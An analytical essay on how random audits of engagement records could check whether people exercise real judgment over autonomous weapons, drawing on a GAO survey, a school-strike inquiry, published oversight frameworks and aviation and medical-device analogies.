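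A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tools could catch old images, including in files that led to successful strikes. They would be less useful for finding out whether anyone had looked at the images, and staff might come to rely on the new checks as they had on the old ones.

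The public may not learn much from this investigation. Investigators began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relayed a CNN report. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the work had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released a report and said the matter was still under investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry and promised Congress transparency in May. Because he is also in charge of the Iran operation, he is in a strong position to influence what others learn about it. United Nations investigators did not wait for his inquiry to finish, and in September they found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

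### The GAO's survey of AI projects

Investigators of any future attack with an AI weapon will want to know what the software did, and their ability to find out will depend on whether someone was monitoring it. The Government Accountability Office asked about such monitoring in its survey of ten AI projects, published on 14 October 2026. The projects, each from a different part of the department, included tools that identify targets and process surveillance.

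KJZZ reported that the three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment, though another office may have that job. But the builders of a system that users will need to monitor should know who will do it, because the engineers have to decide what data to store. The department's tenets for responsible AI encourage "real-time monitoring".

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified operational risks, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that those teams look for risks. But these officials build AI systems, so we can learn little from their answers about how operators use the systems.

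Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help such teams, had only three of its ten posts filled in February. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the department reorganized the AI office above the division. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished.

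A council where parts of the department were supposed to share information did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During those months, four parts of the department had problems that joint discussion could have eased, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026). Offices also interpreted the guidance on responsible AI differently, which makes it more likely that two programs would keep different data about similar weapons, and harder for an investigator to compare them.

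Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that people need a solid understanding of what a military AI system can and can't do to exercise appropriate human judgment over it, and that they gain this understanding through development, rigorous testing and training. He also thought the staff shortage could make it harder to teach troops when to distrust a machine. Better training would make operators more likely to use their judgment, but the department would still need information from operations to learn whether they had.

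The GAO recommended that the department give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Neither recommendation would require anyone to examine engagements. A fully staffed division could help programs decide what their weapons should record about operators' decisions, if the department gave it that task.

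## How a routine audit of human judgment could work

In a routine audit, examiners would read engagement records chosen at random, whether or not anything had gone wrong. No published American rule sets up such an audit for autonomous weapons, so anyone designing one would have to decide what the weapons record, which records to sample, who reads them and who must act on the results.

The auditors would also need a claim to check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits of AI systems from tests. Testers observe how a system behaves under particular conditions, while auditors judge whether the evidence is adequate for a stated claim and explain the limits of that judgment. For the imaginary loitering munition, the claim might be that people in one brigade made an informed decision before at least 95 percent of activations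 between March and May. Auditors could conclude that the claim was probably true, probably false, or impossible to settle from the records.

### What the engagement record has to contain

Auditors would examine activation decisions, so four munitions launched into one box would share one record. For the imaginary munition, it would need to hold roughly this:

| Item | What the console stores | What an auditor could learn |
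|---|---|---|
| Versions | Software, target model and map data | Whether the crew used the weapon that officials approved |
| Mode | Video or map setting | What people still had to decide after launch |
| Orders in force | Rules of engagement, largest permitted box, who may approve, expiry dates | Whether the activation stayed within its limits |
| Display | The imagery on the screen and its age | What the operator and commander could have seen |
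| Inputs and times | Boxes drawn and redrawn, footage opened, approvals, each to the second | What they did with the information |
| Warnings | Each alert and the response to it | Whether anyone dismissed a warning unread |
| Refusals | Requests turned down, launches called off | When people decided against an attack |
| Reason | A sentence or two from whoever approved | What that person had in mind |
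| Outcome | Damage assessment, any known break-off | Whether the attack went as intended |

An ordinary event log would leave out much of this. *Brain API* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents that carry out software tasks, compares a standard log, which holds one request and one verdict, with a fuller record of each decision. It uses six questions an auditor might ask, such as what else the system considered and why it rejected each alternative. An auditor could answer two from the log and all six from the fuller record. The designers chose the questions, which probably favored their own record, but the difference would be similar for a weapon. An auditor could not tell from a log that held only "map setting, box approved 06:14, launched 06:15" whether the commander had considered waiting an hour or using the video setting.

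Rejected options are important evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log the plans an agent rejects, and that the organizations using the agents protect the logs from tampering. Both recommendations make sense for weapons. The careful company once redrew a box to leave out a quarry, and on another day decided not to launch. A console that stored only launches would lose the clearest evidence of that company's judgment.

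The record needs a copy of the orders because commanders change them, sometimes twice in a week. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal and technical system in which an autonomous military system would carry its rules of engagement and mission plan as registered files. For each decision, it would record the version of the orders that applied and a digital fingerprint of the data, and it would link approvals to a named officer. One risk they want to address is that an inquiry into civilian harm could not establish who authorized an attack, under which orders and on what data. The proposal is untested, and they leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

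Auditors could try to assemble all this afterwards from order messages, shift rosters and intelligence reports, but units keep these in different systems and may delete them at different times. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on how organizations document decisions, argues for creating a single record when a decision is made, with enough in it for a reader to understand the decision. It also warns that record-keeping has costs and side effects, which is a reason to have the console collect nearly everything and ask the commander for at most two sentences.

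### Drawing the records and reading them

The audit office would start from the ammunition accounts. Each munition has a serial number, so a unit could not keep an activation out of the audit by losing the record. The office would add refused and abandoned requests from the consoles. At the end of the audit period, it would select records with a random number generator, so no crew would know in advance which decisions the auditors would read.

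Auditors could also pick extra records from situations that worry them, such as launches near towns. They would have to report these separately, because a sample with too many difficult cases would make the brigade look worse than it is.

Software could check every record for simple warning signs, such as a box larger than the orders allowed or footage that nobody opened. People would then read the random sample for problems the programmers had not anticipated.

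Two people would read each record separately. One should have commanded crews with the same munition in another brigade, and so know what a rushed night launch is like. The other could be a lawyer or a specialist in human error who works for the audit office. Each would receive everything in the record up to the moment of activation, but not the outcome, and would answer the same questions:

1. Who took part in the decision, and what did each person have to decide?
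2. What did they know about the area, and how old was the information?
3. What did they do with it before launch?
4. Did the mode, the box and the time limit fit the orders and the approved use?
5. What else could they have done?
6. If the area had contained a reason to refuse, would they probably have noticed?

The last question is the hardest and the most useful, because it distinguishes an expert who approves at a glance from a commander who approves out of habit. The readers would grade each decision adequate, deficient or impossible to tell. They would then interview the people involved in every decision graded deficient or impossible to tell, and in some graded adequate, so that an interview request would not imply an accusation.

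### How published frameworks compare

Existing frameworks for overseeing autonomous systems cover parts of this process. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) starts from a grid that Verdiesen and Dignum had drawn up with Santoni de Sio, co-author of the tracking and tracing conditions. Its columns are the periods before, during and after deployment, and its rows are the technology, the people who use it and the institutions that govern them. When the system is autonomous, two of the cells for the period during deployment are empty, because no operator controls the system's individual actions and no institution supervises it.

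Their answer is a "glass box" built around the drone. They treat the drone itself as a black box that nobody can inspect inside, and check only what people can observe before and after the flight. The first stage turns values into concrete norms. For example, lawfulness might become a rule to stay out of restricted zones. In the second stage, evaluators check whether the drone and its operators followed the norms, and they can do slow or expensive checks at random intervals. Reviewers then hold people to account and use their findings to shape the norms for the next deployment.

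Verdiesen and colleagues applied this to an example of an unarmed military surveillance drone that has no contact with its operator in flight. The evaluator compares the drone's path with three norms (stay in the area of operations, avoid a restricted zone and avoid a jamming threat) and writes any violations into a debrief report. They call it a toy example and acknowledge that it omits steps of real mission planning and cannot detect or stop a violation during the flight.

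The method would suit the map setting, which also has no radio link. One norm could require someone to open imagery less than an hour old before each launch. An audit using that norm would catch the commander who approves by habit, since he stopped opening the footage after the first week. If the norm required only that a commander approve each mission, he would pass every time. The people who write the norms therefore largely determine how much judgment the glass box can detect. Even under the stricter norm, he would pass if he opened the footage without looking at it.

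*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) offers a score instead of a procedure. The score rates how well a state understands a cyber weapon (weighted 0.25) and how well it can predict the weapon's behavior (0.25), override it (0.30), step in before it is too late (0.10) and audit it (0.10). To get full marks for auditing, the state must log each action, keep the logs and let a body outside the deploying unit review them.

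This is a good definition of an auditable weapon, but its weight in the score is too low. A weapon with perfect marks on the first four dimensions and no surviving log would score 0.90. Nayak and colleagues calculate a pass mark of 0.875 for a case in which the most civilian-looking target is 85 percent likely to be civilian, so a weapon that nobody could audit would pass in that case. They recognize that a total can hide a weak part, also recommend checking each dimension separately, and describe their weights as illustrative. The score also measures only whether auditors could examine a weapon's actions, so a state could earn full marks without anyone reading the logs.

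*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* comes closer to the auditors' questions. It divides control into awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Awareness includes knowing what other objects are in the target area, and these can differ between attacks even when the weapon and operator are the same.

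### Four hundred activations

Suppose the brigade activates the munition 400 times in three months, and in 40 cases nobody checks the area first. Five percent of all the areas operators first draw are unsuitable because they contain a farm or a busy road. For simplicity, assume that anyone who checks an unsuitable area notices the problem and redraws the box.

The 360 checked areas include 18 unsuitable ones, which the operators fix. The 40 unchecked areas include two unsuitable ones, and those two strikes go wrong. If investigators look into one wrongful strike in four, they will examine, on average, 0.5 of the 40 unchecked activations, and there is a 56 percent chance (0.75 times 0.75) that they examine none. The other 38 activations hit tanks or nothing, so nobody has a reason to investigate them.

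Suppose that auditors draw 59 of the 400 records at random. They can expect to draw 5.9 of the 40 unchecked activations, nearly 12 times as many as the investigators would examine. The chance that they draw none is about one in 850.

| | Inquiry after a wrongful strike | Random audit of 59 records |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked activations examined, on average | 0.5 of 40 | 5.9 of 40 |
| Wrongful strikes examined, on average | 0.5 of 2 | 0.3 of 2 |
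| Records that someone has to read | Usually one or none | 59 |

The second row of the table is a reason to keep both procedures. Auditors would probably miss both wrongful strikes, and an army that relied on the audit alone would neglect the people it had harmed.

The number 59 comes from the same arithmetic as the trials without failures. If 5 percent of the records in a large file are deficient, the chance that 59 random ones are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent, so a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one deficient record. If the file has only 400 records, that chance rises slightly to about 96 percent, and 55 records would be enough for 95 percent.

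Estimating how common deficient records are takes more evidence than finding one. If the auditors found six among the 59, their best estimate would be 10 percent, but the true share could plausibly lie between 4 and 21 percent. They couldn't quite rule out that the brigade had met its 95 percent target, because if exactly 5 percent of the 400 records were deficient, a draw of 59 would contain six or more about 6 percent of the time. They should report that the brigade's claim was probably false.

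These figures also assume that the readers recognize every deficient decision. If they recognized two out of three, they would find about four. The workload would be modest. If each reader spent three hours on a record, the two would need 354 hours in total, or about nine working weeks for one person, not counting interviews.

### Measures that can mislead

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models write and test, suggests indicators of whether human review is real. They include the median review time compared with the time available, and the rate at which reviewers override the machine compared with its known error rate. Both could help auditors of weapon use read cases faster, but neither can replace reading them.

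Auditors could use decision time to pick out cases for questions, but they should not grade a decision by it. A commander who approves a box three seconds after the request arrives can't have watched 90 seconds of footage in between, but he might have studied the same area for an hour the night before. A long decision time can also mislead, because a commander might open a request, spend six minutes on the radio about something else and then tap "approve".

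Refusal rates have a similar weakness. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes is not reviewing its output. That is right over a long run but may be wrong over a short one. If one request in 50 is bad, there is a 45 percent chance that 40 requests contain no bad ones, and a perfect reviewer would then approve them all. For 400 requests, the chance is about one in 3,000. So the commander's 40 approvals in a row prove little by themselves, but 400 would be strong evidence that the commander was not reviewing the requests.

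A high refusal rate can also mislead. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean that oversight is good, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers. A unit might refuse many requests because its headquarters sends bad ones, or because its commander knows that auditors count refusals.

Agreement between two readers is easy to overrate, though it seems a more reliable measure. Suppose each reader grades 90 percent of the records adequate. Even if their grades were unrelated, they would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 times 0.9, plus 0.1 times 0.1). If they actually agreed on 86 percent, their agreement beyond chance would be only about a fifth of the maximum possible.

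Readers can also agree and all be wrong. Nayak and colleagues had three copies of a large language model score their 12 cases independently. The copies' scores agreed almost perfectly, at 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but for the documented operations they were lower than the researchers' scores by 0.20 on average. Two officers from the same school could likewise share a blind spot. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which measured agreement among people who review AI agents' actions, concludes that there is no single correct answer to compare the reviewers with. An audit office should therefore publish the disagreements and not force readers to settle them.

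A more basic limit of all these measures is that a log records what people pressed and opened, not what they thought. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers supervising an AI agent, distinguishes perceived oversight (how careful people believe they were), behavioral oversight (what they visibly did to check), and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed a planted defect). An engagement record shows behavioral oversight, and an interview can add perceived oversight. To measure effective oversight, auditors would need to know that something was wrong with the area, which is true of only 20 of the 400 activations in the example.

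If nobody opened the footage or had any other source of information about the area, the audit can still establish for certain that nobody made an informed decision, whatever they remember thinking. It is always harder to establish that someone did, because a person can look at a screen without taking anything in. Auditors would have stronger evidence if operators made their own assessment before the software displayed its suggestion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for rubber-stamping, along with written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing, and audits of a sample of agreements. On the video setting, the operator could mark what looked like a tank before the software marked anything. That would take a few seconds, which air defense crews may not have.

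### Objections and replies

Officers may object that auditors will judge them with hindsight. Anyone who knows that a box contained a clinic is likely to think that the clinic was obvious. The audit can reduce this effect by giving auditors only what people could have known before activation. This standard would be familiar, because the legal test in the law of war is already whether a decision was reasonable on the information available at the time. The auditors could then learn the outcome and grade the case again, and the audit office could count the changed grades to see how strongly hindsight affects them. Concealing outcomes wouldn't work for well-known strikes, but a random sample would include few of those.

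Nobody can write explanations while missiles are arriving, but the console would create most of the record automatically, and auditors could wait weeks to read it. The sample also wouldn't have to grow as the fighting did. Drawing 59 records gives the same 95 percent chance of finding a deficient one whether the brigade makes 4,000 activations or 40,000. Where a standing order sets the pace, as at the imaginary airfield, auditors could examine that order once for all the launches under it.

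The audit would still be a burden. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that every extra request uses up attention that a reviewer will need for the dangerous case, and the same applies to a commander who has to type reasons. The experienced officers who would make the best auditors are also the ones commanders least want to give up during a war.

Auditors will lose some data to jamming and destruction. A munition destroys itself when it hits a tank, and without a radio link it sends nothing back. But the evidence of human judgment is created before launch and stays on the console. Blycha and colleagues propose that an autonomous system send back its records when its link is restored, which would help with drones that return. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of a decision investigators can still trace when part of the chain is missing.

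If whole records are missing, auditors should count them and calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose nine of the 59 records are lost and three of the remaining 50 are deficient. The deficient share of the sample would be 5 percent if the nine lost decisions were all sound and 20 percent if they were all deficient. Ignoring the lost records would give a misleadingly precise 6 percent, especially if units lose the most data under the greatest pressure. Auditors should visit a unit that lost far more records than its neighbors, whatever the result.

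Secrecy need not rule out an audit, because auditors can have security clearances. Rules of engagement and sensor ranges are properly secret, and an enemy who learned the largest permitted box could plan around it. But the top audit score in Nayak and colleagues' model requires review outside the deploying unit and does not require publication. The department could give the full findings to Congress's armed services committees and publish only the number of records drawn and the number of deficient, missing and unresolved ones. The public would have to trust the auditors, but it could ask about the published numbers.

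A subtler danger is defensive record-keeping. Commanders who know that auditors may read their reasons could write phrases that fit any case, such as "area assessed, no civilians observed". They might also turn down sound requests because a refused attack cannot kill the wrong people, and soldiers waiting for support could die as a result. Auditors could compare the written reasons across records, since a sentence that appears 40 times does not explain any particular decision, and check them against the footage the commander opened. They should also examine whether refusals were sound. The strongest protection is to keep audit interviews out of disciplinary files, except for suspected crimes, so that people have less to gain from hiding a mistake.

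Auditors in the same chain of command as the crews may go easy on their superiors. The admiral who ordered the inquiry into the Minab school strike was also running the war with Iran. An audit office could report instead to the department's inspector general or to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Netherlands had a more independent arrangement as of 2021, in which Dutch forces filed a report after each use of a weapon and the military police passed it to the public prosecution office. Prosecutors look for crimes, however, so they are unlikely to pursue an operator who approved an attack out of habit if it hit a legitimate target such as a tank.

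Outsiders may not know how a tired crew works, so one of the two readers should be an experienced commander from elsewhere. An office within the department also has limited independence, because the defense secretary can cut its budget no matter whom it reports to.

### What the findings could change

The remedy should depend on where the deficient records come from. If they come mostly from one company, its superiors could suspend the map setting there or require a second person to check each box. If operators in every company misread the same part of the screen, the Army would need to fix the interface or the training course. If crews everywhere were launching on imagery several hours old, the officials who approved the weapon should see the evidence, because they assumed crews would use fresh imagery.

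That last kind of finding would not reach them automatically, because careless use is not on the list of changes that require a new senior review. The department could add audit results to the list and set the threshold in advance. Suppose that four or more deficient records in a sample of 59 triggered a new review. If 10 percent of the brigade's 400 activations were deficient, the sample would trigger a review about 87 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were deficient, it would do so about 2 percent of the time. The officials might then restrict the munition to the video setting until the Army had corrected the problem.

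According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), legal reviewers may specify corrective actions for a weapon that fails a review. They could also add conditions of use later if an audit showed that crews were not using the munition as they had assumed.

Changes are harder to make in the paperwork for buying weapons. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's software acquisition rules to a hypothetical AI targeting program. The program would be subject to the department's policies on responsible AI, but the core guidance requires no document dedicated to human oversight. There would therefore be no obvious place to file an audit finding about oversight, and the next program manager might never see it.

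Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, also examines how the review after one deployment can inform the rules for the next. Dutch reviews of whole missions often failed to influence the next mandate because the United Nations or NATO wrote the mandate and the Dutch government did the review. The US Army might do better with its own orders and training, since it controls both.

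Airlines already have a return path like this. They record data on ordinary flights, and software flags events such as an approach that is too fast or too steep, even when the landing was uneventful. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires operators of large airliners to run such programs. In the United States, usually only a pilot whom colleagues trust, often called the gatekeeper, can link a flagged event to a particular crew. The Federal Aviation Administration agrees not to use data from approved programs to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. If many crews have the same trouble at one airport, the airline can change its training or ask for a different approach route.

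A gatekeeper would suit the munition audit, because soldiers could talk to someone from their own trade without their commander learning their names. But a well-judged attack has no clear numerical limits like those airlines use for a good approach. Airline pilots also have a personal reason to welcome warnings about their own flying, because they share the danger with their passengers, while an operator several kilometers behind the front is not exposed to the same danger as the people in the box. The exception for deliberate acts would have to include knowingly ignoring the orders on checking an area, because a confidential safety program should not protect a commander who ordered a reckless attack.

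Medical devices are the better comparison for how an approval can be changed. After a device goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must report certain malfunctions and any deaths or serious injuries the device may have caused, including through user error. The Food and Drug Administration can order further studies, require new warnings and withdraw approval. It ordered studies of surgical mesh for one type of pelvic repair in 2012, moved the mesh into its highest risk class in 2016 and told the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it for that purpose in 2019. The agency could thus reverse a decision about a whole product because of what had happened to patients.

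Seven years passed between the first orders and the end of sales, which would be a long time in a war. The reporting system also relies heavily on somebody noticing harm, so by itself it would miss the uneventful attacks, just as investigators do. The greatest difference is that the Food and Drug Administration does not make or use the devices it regulates, whereas the Pentagon buys, approves and fights with its weapons. Officials who reopened an approval after an audit would be questioning their own department's decision, possibly while its troops were relying on the weapon.
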